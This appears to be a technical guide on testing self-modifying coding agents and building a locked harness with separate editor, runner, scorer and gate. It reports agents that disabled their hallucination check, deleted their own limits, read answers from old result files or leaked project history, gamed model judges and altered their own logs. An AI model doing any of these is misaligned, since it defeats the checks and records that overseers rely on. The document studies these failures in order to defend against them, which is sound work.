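Two hundred tasks are still too few to detect small gains reliably. If the edit changes the result on 20% of tasks and the true gain is 4 points, the developers would need about 970 tasks for an 80% chance of a p-value below 0.05. They should do this calculation before the freeze, since it may show that the planned test would probably be inconclusive.

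### Several attempts at each task

Repeating each task reduces the noise without requiring new tasks. With n tasks and k attempts by each version, the standard error of the measured gain is

√((s² + 2v/k) / n)

where v is the variance of one attempt at a task and s is how much the edit's true effect varies from task to task. Suppose v is 0.15 and s is 20 percentage points. With 200 tasks, the standard error falls from 4.1 points with one attempt to 2.4 with four and 1.5 with 48. It can't fall below 1.4 points, because more attempts don't show how the edit would work on other tasks.

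The task has to remain the unit of analysis. With 48 attempts at each of 200 tasks, each version has 9,600 results, but treating them as 9,600 separate tasks would give a standard error of about 0.6 points, less than half the correct figure.

Fan, He and colleagues (2026) followed this principle in *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents*. Their agent, the open model Qwen3.5-27B, does simulated household chores in ALFWorld and changes its own weights by rewriting one of its 1,184 tensors (arrays of numbers). Weight changes are outside the kind of self-modification discussed here, so the study is useful here only for its test procedure.

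In four sessions, the agent studied its failures on practice tasks and tested possible edits. Before keeping an edit, it could ask for one confirmation on 256 practice tasks that it couldn't run during the session. It kept one edit. In another session, an edit appeared to help in the agent's own tests but not in the confirmation, so the agent withdrew it.

The researchers tested the edit they had kept on tasks outside the practice set. They had fixed the tasks, random seeds, statistical test and significance level of 0.01 before the first attempt, and they calculated the main result once, after the last attempt. The agents with and without the edit each attempted every task 48 times, using the same new seeds.

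The statistical test starts with the difference between the two versions' success rates on each task. If the edit had no effect, each difference would be as likely to be positive as negative. The test therefore flips the signs at random 100,000 times and counts how often the resulting average is at least as far from zero as the observed average. With one attempt per task, this is equivalent to the coin-toss test.

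The edited agent completed 45.2% of its attempts and the original 41.6%, a gain of 3.6 points (95% interval 1.9 to 5.2, p < 0.0001). The share of steps the agent wasted by taking no action fell by 6.4 points, compared with 6.3 in the confirmation. Such close agreement is more likely when the confirmation tasks played no part in designing the edit, because selection then does little to inflate the confirmation result.

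This was the second test of the same edit. After the first, which used eight attempts per task, Fan and colleagues concluded that nearly all the variation between tasks came from the random seeds, and they increased the number of attempts to 48. They report only the second test. Testing twice gave the edit two chances to pass, but doubling the p-value to account for this would still leave it far below 0.01.

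The gain may depend more on the token budget. A reply could contain at most 512 tokens, and the original agent often reached this limit before choosing an action. The edited agent did so less often, so the edit might help much less with a higher limit. Anyone reusing the result would need to know the limit.

### After a failed test

Suppose the new bug-fixing harness gets the smaller gain, with 24 tasks newly solved and 16 newly failed. The developers keep the old harness and report the result with its interval, which still includes a useful improvement. They can plan a larger test of the same candidate on new tasks. They can also read the transcripts to see what went wrong, but the 200 tasks then become search tasks and can't provide a clean test of the next version.

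Researchers shouldn't add attempts until the p-value falls below 0.05, look for a group of tasks on which the new harness happened to do well, or try the runner-up on the same tasks. If they expect to need a second look at the data, they can write it into the plan and require a p-value below 0.025 at each look, which keeps the total risk of a false positive at 5% or less.

A server failure gives no information about either harness, so the plan can define such failures in advance and require a rerun of both versions on every affected task. Without a definition, the developers might rerun only the tasks where a crash hurt the new version.

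Testing more candidates raises the chance that a useless one passes, even if each is tested on new tasks. A useless candidate has about a 2.5% chance of appearing significantly better. If the developers test ten useless candidates, the chance that at least one passes is about 22%. They should report how many candidates they tested, or set a limit on false positives for the whole series. Fan and colleagues calculated such a limit, 10.2%, for all their planned tests and additional measures.

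### Repairing a failure without raising the score

An edit may break other tasks even if the task that prompted it now passes, so that pass alone is not enough to count the edit as a success.

In He's first experiment, the small model Qwen3-4B answered 180 reasoning questions and revised its own written instructions. For each revision, it received one randomly chosen failure and the correct answer. Because the choice was random, the model's other failures are a fair comparison. If the example had no influence, the revision would be just as likely to fix another failure as the one shown.

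The original instructions led to 37 failures. Of 27 revised versions, 14 corrected the answer to the question that had prompted them, compared with 7.6 expected by chance. Yet the average score fell by 19 points. A typical revision fixed about ten failures but broke about 44 correct answers, often because it had rewritten the line that controlled reasoning length and answer format. Accepting other formats and allowing longer answers recovered about half the loss.

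The second experiment, which had the hashed plan, moved that line into the locked part. It used 180 questions for finding failures, another 180 for validation and 240 for testing. To see whether the example itself mattered, the experiment kept the target question the same and changed which failure the model saw. These are the results for Qwen3-4B when it could rewrite all its instructions:

| Failure shown to the model | Revisions that fixed the target | Net change on the test questions |
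| --- | --- | --- |
| The target question | 60% | +1.3 points |
| Another question of the same type | 47% | +1.4 points |
| A question of a different type | 26% | +1.0 point |

Seeing the target more than doubled the repair rate compared with seeing a different type of question, but the net change on the test questions was nearly the same in both cases. With revisions limited to one section of the instructions also included, the repair rate was 20 points higher after seeing the target's own failure than after seeing a similar question (95% interval, 8.5 to 31.8 points). For a second model, Phi-4-mini, the difference was 6.7 points and not statistically significant.

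The test gains depended on the starting instructions. Half of the revisions began from instructions with a deliberately wrong rule, to round arithmetic results to the nearest ten. Those revisions raised Qwen3-4B's test score by 2.2 to 4.4 points on average, because removing that rule fixed many questions. Revisions of the correct instructions lowered the score slightly. An edit is more likely to help on new tasks if it removes a cause shared by many failures, though experiments with planted errors and two small models can't show how often real harnesses contain such causes.

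The same analysis is possible for the DGM, which usually prompted an edit with a randomly chosen failed task. In its public logs, 12 of 145 edits fixed the task that prompted them, compared with 16.4 expected by chance. The edits therefore show no sign of working better on those tasks than on other failed tasks, although they were meant to help on any project.

The paper also simulated the DGM's search with edits that helped or hurt by varying amounts but had no effect on average. The best simulated agent typically reached 51%, close to the real run's 50%. Selection alone could therefore have produced the rise, though the simulation doesn't prove that the real edits also had no effect on average.

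### A better agent or a better improver

An agent can therefore improve a lot over a search without getting any better at improving itself. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, by Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), separates these two claims. To show that the final agent is better, researchers only need to freeze it and compare it with the original on unseen tasks, giving both agents the same budget per task. Showing that the agent became better at improving itself requires a different comparison, because that claim is about the procedure that writes the edits.

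Many studies run the whole search twice, once with an editor that can change and once with the original editor. The DGM did this by having the original agent write every edit, which lowered the best score. This comparison shows whether letting the editor change helps over a whole run. But the two editors soon work on different harnesses, so a lucky early edit in one run can affect everything that follows.

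The advantage of self-editing in DGM is hard to interpret. In its logs, about half of the SWE-bench edits produced a working agent when agents edited themselves, compared with a third when the original agent wrote the edits. An analysis by He found no sign that better agents wrote edits with larger gains, so the advantage may have come mainly from having more working candidates to choose from. The original agent perhaps produced fewer because it struggled with code that looked less and less like its own.

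A same-start comparison, which Chen and colleagues call a swap test, avoids this problem. For the bug-fixing agent it would work as follows:

1. Freeze the editor from the first round and the editor from round 20.
2. Give each one a copy of the same starting harness, the same search tasks and the same budget.
3. Let each editor run several independent searches, without changing the editor itself.
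4. Freeze the best harness from each search, using the same selection rule, and test them all on the same unseen tasks.

If the later editor produces higher-scoring harnesses, it is better at improving that starting harness. Hyperagents made this kind of comparison by giving the original task agent to an evolved meta agent, and STOP did so by comparing improvers on new tasks.

Such evidence is rare. Chen and colleagues read 114 studies, 90 of which described their own systems as recursive self-improvement. Of those 90, 60% tested the result on tasks not used for selection, and 22% tested the results of two or more runs of the full loop. Twenty-six studies claimed a better improvement procedure. Most of those 26 reported some related comparison, but only four compared an earlier and a later procedure from the same starting point with the same budget.

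The number of searches matters more here than the number of test tasks, because each search gives only one result about the editor. With three searches per editor, there are 20 ways to divide the six results into two groups of three. Even if every search with the improved editor outscores every search with the original, a rank-based test gives a two-sided p-value of 0.1. AIDE² ran three searches with each editor, so such a test could not have reached 0.05. With five searches per editor, the lowest possible p-value is about 0.008.

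## Systems whose evaluator changes or is left out

Comparing an early editor with a later one only works if the same evaluator scores both. But a fixed evaluator can be wrong, as the Infinity Machine's planet-search scorers were. It can also become too easy, because no edit can raise the score once the current harness solves every validation task. Some work has no benchmark at all. A program can check whether an agent correctly predicted a conference's decision on an old paper, but not whether a paper the agent has just written is good.

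Some systems therefore replace the evaluator during the search or have an agent write it, while others choose edits without running any benchmark tasks.

### The Red Queen Gödel Machine: an evaluator that evolves

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, the RQGM, that improves its evaluator along with its agent. Each version in its archive is a folder of code containing a task agent (e.g. one that writes papers), an evaluator (e.g. one that reviews them) and a meta agent that edits both. The code that runs the search and records the scores is locked.

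The search is divided into epochs, and within an epoch one frozen evaluator scores every task agent. Meanwhile, the system tests newer evaluators on an anchor, a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as old papers and the decisions on them. At the end of the epoch it does the following:

1. It compares the current evaluator with the newer ones on the anchor.
2. It replaces the current evaluator only if a newer one scores higher.
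3. After a replacement, it deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator and keeps the rest, such as results from ordinary tests.
4. The new evaluator scores an old agent again when the search returns to that agent, using saved outputs.

The comparison uses a cautious estimate of accuracy, so that an evaluator can't win through a few lucky answers:

cautious score = 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + right answers, 1 + wrong answers) distribution

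An evaluator with 8 right answers out of 10 scores about 0.53, and one with 70 out of 100 scores about 0.62, so the second ranks higher despite its lower raw accuracy.

Without an anchor, an agent and its evaluator could drift together towards work that only the evaluator rates highly. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of its outputs while their accuracy against hidden answers stayed the same. Iacob and colleagues point out that evaluators can still drift if the anchor is poor, and that even a good anchor confines them to its own standard.

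### What the comparison with a frozen evaluator showed

In one run, Iacob and colleagues never replaced the reviewer. By the end, it accepted all 75 of the writing agent's validation papers, so the score could no longer guide the search. The reviewer's accuracy on the anchor was 78% in this run and 91% in a run that allowed replacements. The 91% figure comes from only 57 judgements and is probably somewhat high, because the search had used the anchor to choose the reviewer.

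The researchers also compared writing agents from two full searches, one with a fixed evaluator and one with the RQGM, at about the same search cost. Each agent wrote 100 papers, and four AI reviewers judged them:

| Reviewer | Accepts from fixed-evaluator search | Accepts from RQGM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt written by people | 1% | 2% |
| Published Hyperagents reviewer | 12% | 43% |
| Reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search | 64% | 81% |
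| RQGM's own reviewer | 10% | 29% |

The RQGM's papers did better even with the three reviewers that had not evolved alongside the writer. But the reviewers hardly agreed on what to accept, and their acceptance rates for the same papers ranged from 2% to 81%. All four ran on the same base model, and no person read the papers. Chen and colleagues warn about this situation, in which the final grader may share the errors of the evaluator that guided the search, even though the tasks are new. The result shows that AI reviewers favor these papers more, but not whether the papers are better.

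AI reviewers can also favour AI-written text. The reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted 45% of human papers but 64% to 86% of AI-written ones. To correct this, the RQGM collected the AI-written papers that an outgoing reviewer had accepted and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted about 30% of both groups, but its accuracy on human papers was 80%, compared with 88% for the reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search. The correction assumes that the collected papers deserved rejection, which nobody checked.

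Programming tasks already have ordinary tests, and the RQGM adds an evolving code reviewer as a second source of scores. On 28 held-out tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, its best agent solved 23 (82.1%), against 21 (75.0%) for the search with a fixed evaluator. With so few tasks, the difference could easily be chance.

The code reviewer probably did little to guide that search, because the reviewers in use before the winning agent appeared approved more than 80% of the patches that failed the tests. On patches that earlier reviewers had also judged, the final reviewer approved 19% of the failing ones, down from 85%, but also only 47% of the correct ones, down from 89%. If evolving a reviewer helped the coding agent, it may have been because the two share code. Of the accepted code changes, 83% affected shared code or both agents.

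### An agent that writes its own verifier

The Infinity Machine has an autonomous mode that starts from a research goal in plain text. An agent called the scout chooses an open problem and writes the whole task, including the verifier, the program that scores solutions. Outside this mode, a new evaluator stays inactive until a person approves it. Ganesan replaces that approval with three checks:

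- Known cases: the scout supplies at least four solutions with known outcomes. The locked part of the system runs the verifier on them and confirms that valid solutions get the right values and that invalid ones fail or score no better than the starting solution.
- Adversarial audit: another agent checks that the problem is still open and that the scout has the current record. It also tries to construct invalid solutions that the verifier accepts. The locked part runs all of these through the verifier, and the audit fails if even one succeeds.
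- Independent re-check: after the search, a third agent receives the problem statement and the best solution but not the verifier. It writes its own checking program, and the system compares the two results.

The first run was a search for the largest set of 16-bit code words that can survive the loss of any two bits. The scout set the record to beat at 215 words, a figure from a recent paper. The auditing agent found a public leaderboard with sets of up to 223 words, downloaded the largest, and confirmed that it was valid. Without this check, the system could have rediscovered a known set and reported it as a new record. The scout corrected the task, and the search ended in a tie at 223 words.

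The second run contained an error that all the checks missed. The task was to sort any 31 numbers with a fixed network of comparisons, using as few comparisons as possible. The scout gave the limits of the scoring scale in the wrong order, so the system calculated

score = (number of comparisons − 175) / (186 − 175)

and gave worse networks higher scores:

| Comparisons | Intended score | Actual score |
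| --- | --- | --- |
| 186 (a standard design) | 0 | 1 |
| 180 (the record) | 0.545 | 0.455 |
| 179 (would beat the record) | 0.636 | 0.364 |

The verifier counted the comparisons correctly, so the known cases passed. The auditing agent assumed the scale worked as intended. The agent that wrote the final report noticed that 0.545 and 0.455 didn't match but didn't find out why. A network with 179 comparisons would have looked worse, so it would never have reached the re-check, which receives only the highest-scoring solution. Ganesan, who had made the same mistake by hand on the chip task, proposes checking that the better of two known cases also gets the better score.

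The search found no such network, so the error didn't change the outcome. All three autonomous runs tied the existing record, at a total cost of $27.42. In each run, the auditing agents constructed between 18 and 24 invalid solutions, and the verifiers rejected all of them. The runs show that agents can write usable verifiers for problems with exact answers, but not that the checks would work for a task such as judging a paper, where no short program can settle the question.

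### Learning from records of earlier edits

If a search never scores its candidates on benchmark tasks, they have no benchmark score to game. *SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026) lets an agent edit a copy of its own code using only records of earlier self-edits. Each record contains the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and their results, and the changes it made. For instance, if the agent had trouble reading a long file while editing itself, the next version can add a tool for viewing part of a file.

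The search follows two lineages for ten generations. One is instructed to build tools for whatever proved difficult, and the other to get better at changing course after a failure. Each lineage reads the latest records from both. A locked program runs the model and its tools, sets the spending limits and saves the records.

The first few generations added exact text replacement and a way to view part of a file, two edits that the Darwin Gödel Machine had found by running benchmark tasks. With GPT-5.6 as the base model, most later edits improved the agent's tools for reading its own records, changes that may be less useful for fixing bugs.

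Yang and colleagues froze the agents before running any benchmark and always tested the last version of each line, so no selection inflated these scores:

| Benchmark (tasks) | Models | Initial agent | Tool-building line | Adaptive line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified (120) | GPT-5.6 | 75.0% | 77.5% | 75.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified (120) | DeepSeek V4 | 81.7% | 86.7% | 86.7% |
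| SWE-bench Multilingual (60) | GPT-5.6 | 53.3% | 60.0% | 58.3% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual (60) | DeepSeek V4 | 68.3% | 66.7% | 73.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89) | GPT-5.6 | 43.8% | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89) | DeepSeek V4 | 65.2% | 73.0% | 71.9% |

The average of the two lines rose in all six rows, which is encouraging, but most of the individual gains are small. The largest, 11.2 points, equals ten tasks. That is about two standard errors if the result changed on a quarter of the tasks, and it is the best of twelve comparisons. Each pair of models also had only one search.

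Two other searches, which scored each revision on ten benchmark tasks, did about as well as *SelfSearch* but cost more. With DeepSeek, they cost $7.90 and $8.59, compared with $4.03 for *SelfSearch*. Ten tasks are too few to guide a search well, so this comparison doesn't rule out a benefit from a larger search set.

The records themselves may have contributed little. On SWE-bench Verified, the DeepSeek agents averaged 86.7% when they could read the records and 83.8% when they could not, a difference of between three and four tasks out of 120.

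### Combining several edits without scoring them

*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes ELITE, a system that uses a different source of evidence, the code of the edits. ELITE reads the agent's code, lists several weaknesses and writes a separate edit for each, always starting from the same version. A program discards any edit that doesn't run or that changes files outside the permitted area.

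A language model then compares the remaining edits, looking for those that work together and those that overlap, conflict, are incomplete or add needless complexity. It combines the compatible ideas into one new version rather than choosing a single edit. This version must pass a stricter check that the agent can still call its tools and complete a basic run. If it fails, the old version stays.

On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, another bug-fixing benchmark, ELITE's score rose from 60.0% to 85.6%. That is within two tasks of the Darwin Gödel Machine (86.7%) and a later variant of it (88.3%). ELITE's search took about a ninth as long as the Darwin Gödel Machine's and about a third as long as the variant's. The final agent also scored 73.3% on SWE-bench Verified and 69.3% on the Polyglot programming exercises. These final scores show that the agent works on other benchmarks, but not how much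 the search improved it.

Ren and colleagues report that performance collapsed when they removed the checks on whether the code worked. Even a search without benchmark scores therefore needs a check that the agent cannot edit. But a check that only tests whether the code runs will accept an edit that makes the agent worse, as happened with GPT-5.6 Luna in Xu's experiment.

Leaving benchmark tasks out of the search would give the developers of the bug-fixing agent a statistical advantage, because they would need no search or validation set and could use all 600 tasks for the final test. If an edit changed the result on 20% of tasks, the standard error of the measured gain would be 1.8 points with 600 tasks, rather than 3.2 with 200. They would lose this advantage if they ran several searches and kept the one with the best test score.

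### Fixed checks that can overrule a model judge

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, draws on months of running loops that rewrite prompts for reviewing contracts, checking legal compliance and rating code. Where no program can decide whether an answer is right, a language model judges it. Wahi argues that the model should only advise and that programs with fixed rules should be able to overrule it.

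In Wahi's system, PROCTOR, one model diagnoses the failures, another drafts an edit to the prompt, and a third, called the Teacher, reviews the draft. A separate agent applies the edit and runs the tasks. An edit survives only if

- it passes the mechanical checks, which limit its size, reject instructions to read files or run commands, and confirm that the prompt still has a valid format,
- the Teacher approves it, and
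- the pass rate on the training cases doesn't fall afterwards.

The Teacher can reject an edit that passed the mechanical checks but can't rescue one that failed them.

Wahi also plants cases that no honest agent could pass, so a perfect score triggers an investigation. The idea came from an accidental error in a set of 47 cases, one of which wrongly required the agent to report a full stop as a serious violation. Some agents passed that case because they had found the expected answers in old result files. They scored 100%, while the same prompt scored 68.1% in a clean sandbox.

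A second loop rewrote the prompt of a judge that rated code from 1 to 5, keeping versions whose ratings were closer to reference ratings. One edit replaced the judge's entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge's answers became unreadable, and the scoring program silently recorded a 3 each time. Because 3 was close to the average reference rating, the mean error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the loop selected that version.

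This failure matters for systems like the RQGM because the loop compared the judge with reference answers. An anchor doesn't help if a constant answer scores well on it or if the scoring program fills in missing answers. Half the papers in the RQGM's anchor were accepted and half were rejected, so a constant answer would be right only 50% of the time.

Over about 50 rounds, PROCTOR's safeguards intervened 13 times. In six of these cases, the edit had passed the mechanical checks and the Teacher had approved it, but the pass rate then fell, once from 88.9% to 33.3%. Rerunning the tasks caught more bad edits than any other safeguard.

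But in some of these loops, a model judge determines the pass rate, and a fixed rule for comparing pass rates doesn't make them reliable. In one loop, an edit filled the agent's explanations with the judge's preferred terms. This raised the reasoning score from 23.1% to 80.0%, although the agent was no better at finding problems. The rule would keep such an edit. Wahi's report is better evidence of how judges fail than of how well the safeguards work, because it includes no comparison without the safeguards and most of its task sets contain fewer than 20 cases.

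### How to replace an evaluator safely

The standard has to stay fixed within each comparison, but people or a separate process can change it between versions. Even the RQGM keeps its evaluator fixed while comparing agents and uses a locked rule to determine when to replace it. These systems therefore don't justify letting an agent change its evaluator at any time.

Suppose the developers of the bug-fixing agent discover that some hidden tests accept incomplete fixes. They could proceed as follows:

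1. Stop the search and freeze the current harness.
2. Repair the tests, without access for the agent.
3. Run the new tests on known good and bad fixes, and confirm that better fixes get higher scores.
4. Score both the old and the new harness with the new tests, and stop using the old scores.

The last step prevents a false comparison. Suppose the old harness scored 50% with the lenient tests and the new harness scores 48% with the strict ones. The new harness looks slightly worse, but it is four points better if the old one scores only 44% with the strict tests. The developers can rescore saved fixes if only the tests have changed, but they have to run both harnesses again if the tasks have changed too.

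Old scores can also distort the search. In one run, Iacob and colleagues kept the scores from retired reviewers, which accumulated until the system stopped replacing reviewers and the search kept returning to the same agents. Developers should choose the new tests before seeing how the two harnesses score on them.

The RQGM, *SelfSearch* and ELITE still rely on fixed benchmarks for their final results, except that fixed panels of AI judges do the final grading for the RQGM's paper-writing and proof-writing agents. PROCTOR sets aside cases at the start but checks the score on them after every round, so they serve more as a warning of overfitting than as a final test. The Infinity Machine's autonomous mode has no test set. Its results depend on two programs written by different agents and on a public record that the agents looked up themselves.

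## A build drawn from the cases

Anyone building a system of this kind has to decide what the agent may edit, what stays locked, what the agent learns after each round, what gets an edit accepted, and which tasks to save for the final test. The main systems made these choices as follows:

| System | The agent may edit | Locked | Feedback for the next edit | What decides acceptance | Untouched test tasks |
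| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its program, prompts and tools | Benchmark, diagnosis step, archive rules | A diagnosis of one failed task | Version runs and can still edit code | Only when run on the other benchmark |
| Hyperagents | Task agent and meta agent | Evaluator, task data, choice of parents | Earlier versions and their results | Much as in the Darwin Gödel Machine | For paper review and robotics |
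| AIDE² | Inner agent's program | Private scoring, selection rule, budgets | Grades of earlier versions | Higher private grade than the best so far | Four outside benchmarks |
| Infinity Machine | Prompts, tools, skills, playbook, meta agent's procedure | Scorers, private data, gate, spending limits | Records of recent runs | Limits on lost score and added cost | None for harness edits |
| Self-Harness | Declared parts, such as instructions | Model and evaluator | Groups of failures | Gain on one task set, loss on neither | None |
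| Agentic Harness Engineering | Prompts, tools, memory, middleware | Scorer, run records, model settings | Transcripts and checked predictions | Failed edits undone, best version reported | In the transfer test and the later retest |
| Meta-Harness | The whole harness program | Base model, test results | Code, scores and transcripts of all candidates | Highest search score | Yes |
| VERSE | Harnesses of the coding agent and the optimizer | Scoring, selection, budgets | Transcripts, draft tests, validation summary | Highest validation score | Yes |
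| Red Queen Gödel Machine | Task agent, evaluator, meta agent | Search code and score records | Scores from the current evaluator | Evaluator frozen for each epoch | For programming |

All nine keep the official scoring or the record of scores out of the agent's reach. They differ more in how they use the scores. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps almost any version that works and lets scores influence only which versions it builds on, while AIDE² and Self-Harness compare every candidate with the current version. The last column varies most. Wang, Ge and colleagues note that many harness optimizers report results on the same benchmark they used for the search.

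The build below is for the coding agent with 600 tasks. It takes its three task sets from VERSE and its locked record of tool calls from the Infinity Machine. Nobody has tested this combination. The pseudocode marks which steps rest on experiments or recorded failures and which rest on engineering judgement.

### Testing the scorer first

A search magnifies any mistake in the scorer, so the developers should look for mistakes before the first round. In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) wrote their own scoring program for a bug-fixing benchmark and tried it on 50 patches known to be correct. It rejected 23 of them because it had five faults.

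Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic-SWE*, found the opposite error, in which tests accept wrong patches. Their paper is mainly about training the weights of coding models, but they first audited 17,861 tasks whose tests rejected the unrepaired code and accepted the human fix. On 5,351 of these tasks, or 30%, a plausible wrong patch also passed every test. One task was to make a program process whole folders. A patch that recognized only the two file types in the bug report's example passed, although users can configure other types. The 30% is an estimate because a language model both wrote the wrong patches and judged them wrong.

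The developers should therefore run each task's tests on the original code, the human fix and a plausible wrong fix. The tests must pass on the human fix and fail on the other two. The developers repair or replace any task that gives different results before dividing the 600 tasks into search, validation and test sets.

### Directories and permissions

*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark of research tasks on which AIDE² was tested, gives each agent a fixed list of files it may edit. The agent decides what to try, a shared program makes the edit, and another runs the experiment. The agent sees only validation results. At the end, the framework runs the version with the best validation result once on the test data. Zou and colleagues divided the work this way to compare agents fairly, but the same division suits a self-modifying agent.

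A list of permitted files protects nothing unless something enforces it. The build enforces it twice, through the operating system's permissions and through a check of every patch. The folders could look like this:

```
/harness/            the only folder whose contents the agent may change
    prompts/  tools/  strategy/  memory/
/feedback/           search transcripts and results; read-only for the agent
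/scratch/            temporary files; deleted after every attempt
/locked/             invisible to the agent
    tasks/           search/  validation/  test/
    scorer/          hidden tests and scoring programs
    gate/            rules, thresholds, permissions, spending limits
    records/         results, tool calls, costs, decisions; append-only
    archive/         every accepted harness, with its hash
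```

Permissions belong in the locked folder because a harness that sets its own permissions could extend them. Shah and Kathrotia recommend that a modified harness never get wider access to files, the network or other programs than its parent had.

Any note in the memory folder that will last beyond one task should be part of a patch and go through the gate, just as code does. Shah and Kathrotia cite work in which a few malicious training tasks led a self-modifying agent to write permanent rules that disabled security checks on later tasks.

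### Separate processes for editing, running, scoring and deciding

Four processes do the work, each under its own account:

| Process | Reads | Writes | Network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Editor | Current harness, search feedback, earlier decisions | A patch to a copy of the harness | Language model only |
| Runner | Candidate, one bug report, one project | A fix, in a fresh container | Language model and approved packages |
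| Scorer | The fix, a clean copy of the project, the hidden tests | Raw test output | None |
| Gate | Patch, hashes, results, costs | Records, archive, choice of current harness | None |

The editor and the runner reach the language model through a locked program called a gateway. The gateway sets the exact model version and reasoning effort, counts tokens, and records each call. Another locked program runs the tools and keeps its own log, which prevents an agent from switching off its hallucination check, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did. Limits also belong outside the harness, since STOP's improvers deleted the ones written in their own prompt.

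The runner never has the hidden tests, and the scorer never uses test files from the runner's container. In RewardHackingAgents, only the combination of a clean scorer and blocked test data stopped the scripted attacker. The scorer still has to execute the agent's fix, which is untrusted code, so it does this in a separate container, and a program outside that container saves the output. A fix could still interfere with the tests while they run, so someone still has to read suspicious patches.

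The editor should be able to test a draft on a few search tasks before submitting it, because it may misidentify a fault if it only reads transcripts. In an experiment by Wang, Ge and colleagues, a model that read transcripts containing a planted fault identified the faulty step or one next to it only 57.3% of the time. The runner also carries out these draft tests, and they count toward the round's budget.

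Permissions can fail, so the gate also checks the locked files against their recorded hashes. Liu and colleagues used a similar safeguard when a model improved the tests for their tasks. The model edited copies of the tests. After each command, a controller compared the originals and the rest of the project with a snapshot and undid any unauthorized change.

### Closing the routes to known solutions

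Somebody has already fixed every bug in the 600 tasks, and the agent may find the fix in the project's stored history or on the internet. To measure the effect, Liu and colleagues ran Qwen3.8-27B, with its weights unchanged, on 60 trials from the benchmark SWE-bench Pro. When the agent had access to both sources, it solved 39 (65.0%), and 19 of these solutions used leaked material. When it had access to neither, it solved 30 (50.0%), and the audit found no leaked solutions. With so few trials, the 15-point drop could partly be chance, but chance can't explain the drop from 19 leaked solutions to none.

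Counting the 19 leaked solutions as failures would have put the solve rate at only 33%, but the agent could apparently have fixed about half of those bugs without the leak. Developers who find a leak should therefore close it and rerun the tasks instead of counting the suspicious results as failures.

Liu and colleagues cite an audit by the company Cursor in which closing the same two routes lowered one leading model's score on SWE-bench Pro from 87.1% to 73.0%. When they trained a smaller model with the history still in place, which rewarded looking for later versions of the project, the share of attempts that did so rose from about 5% at step 10 to 99% by step 200. A harness search doesn't change the weights, but it can have a similar effect by keeping an edit that points the agent to those versions.

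To close the first route, the system removes all later history when it prepares a container, then checks that none remains. The check is needed because the cleaning steps can fail without stopping the run. In one of Liu and colleagues' runs, the cleaning was missing and nobody noticed until step 240.

A rule that blocks all traffic except to the model gateway and a package server closes the second. The rule sits outside the container because the agent could change a setting inside it. Each container also tries a forbidden connection when it starts, and the task attempt is cancelled if the connection succeeds. The package server should offer only releases that predate the bug report, because a later release of the same project may contain the fix. This last restriction is based on engineering judgement.

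Isolating the sandbox from the internet makes some tasks unusable. Nine of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified need internet access for their tests, so even the correct fix fails. Liu and colleagues excluded these nine for every version they compared. The developers of the bug-fixing agent would find such tasks in the initial check if they ran it under the same network rules.

### Spending limits, logs and rollback

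One 40-minute run of the Infinity Machine cost $7.15 and brought the session's total to $13.88, over its $10 budget. Ganesan then added a limit for each run, which a locked program checks before every model call. Another run reached its step limit and lost all its work, so the system now saves the latest state as it goes. The build has limits for each attempt, each candidate and the whole search. Srikanth and colleagues count program execution as well as the model's tokens against the budget, so long computations added by an edit are counted too. The money for the final test is in a separate account so that the search can't use it up.

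Only locked programs write to the log, because an audit cited by Shah and Kathrotia found that agents in commercial coding harnesses could alter or delete their own local logs. For each attempt, the log stores the hashes of the harness and container, the model version, the tool calls, the cost, the agent's fix and the raw test output. Ganesan stores raw output so that a mistake in the score calculation can be corrected without running the agent again. Each attempt also needs a unique name, since two Infinity Machine jobs that started in the same second shared a folder.

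A rejected candidate never becomes the current harness, so the gate rolls back only when an accepted edit turns out to be bad. It then restores the whole earlier folder, including memory, because a note about a tool that no longer exists could mislead the agent.

*SPEAR* (Lu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested automatic rollback in a system that rewrites prompts. If a prompt scores below the best so far on a full evaluation, the system restores the best prompt. Only a full evaluation can set a new best, so the agent can't raise its best score by choosing easy cases. None of the 78 logged runs ended below its starting score, but that would almost always be true of a system that returns its best-scoring prompt. In single-run comparisons, removing rollback made no clear difference.

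Rollback is also only as reliable as the validation score. On one of Lu and colleagues' tasks, agreement with human labels was 0.820 on the cases used for development but 0.377 on separate cases, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Validation is still a better guide than taking the newest version. Wang, Ge and colleagues compared the two choices in 18 searches. In 15 of them, the harness with the best validation score did at least as well on the test tasks as the final one. In the other three, it was at most 1.6 points behind.

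### The whole loop

In this listing, E marks a step supported by an experiment or a recorded failure, and J marks a step based on engineering judgement. Every exact threshold is a judgement, even in steps marked E.

```
PREPARE
  test the scorer on known good and bad fixes                       E
  divide the tasks at random into search, validation and test       E
  record the hash of every locked file                              J
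  set aside the money for the final test                            J
  current = original harness
  score current on the search and validation sets

REPEAT until the round limit or the search budget is reached
  PROPOSE
    the editor writes one patch for a copy of current
    candidate = the copy with the patch applied
  CHECK
    patch changes a path outside /harness/        -> reject         E
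    a locked file no longer matches its hash      -> stop the loop  J
    patch names a task, project or test           -> reject         J
    candidate cannot start or edit a file         -> reject         E
  SEARCH SET
    run candidate on all search tasks
    cost more than 1.5 times that of current      -> reject         J
    score no higher than that of current          -> reject         J
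  VALIDATION SET
    run candidate on all validation tasks
    gain below 4 points                           -> reject         E
    gain above 15 points                          -> hold for a person  J
    otherwise                                     -> accept
  RECORD
    store patch, hashes, raw results, cost and decision             E
    if accepted, current = candidate
    tell the editor the decision but no validation scores           E

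FREEZE
  record the candidate, its settings and the test plan              E
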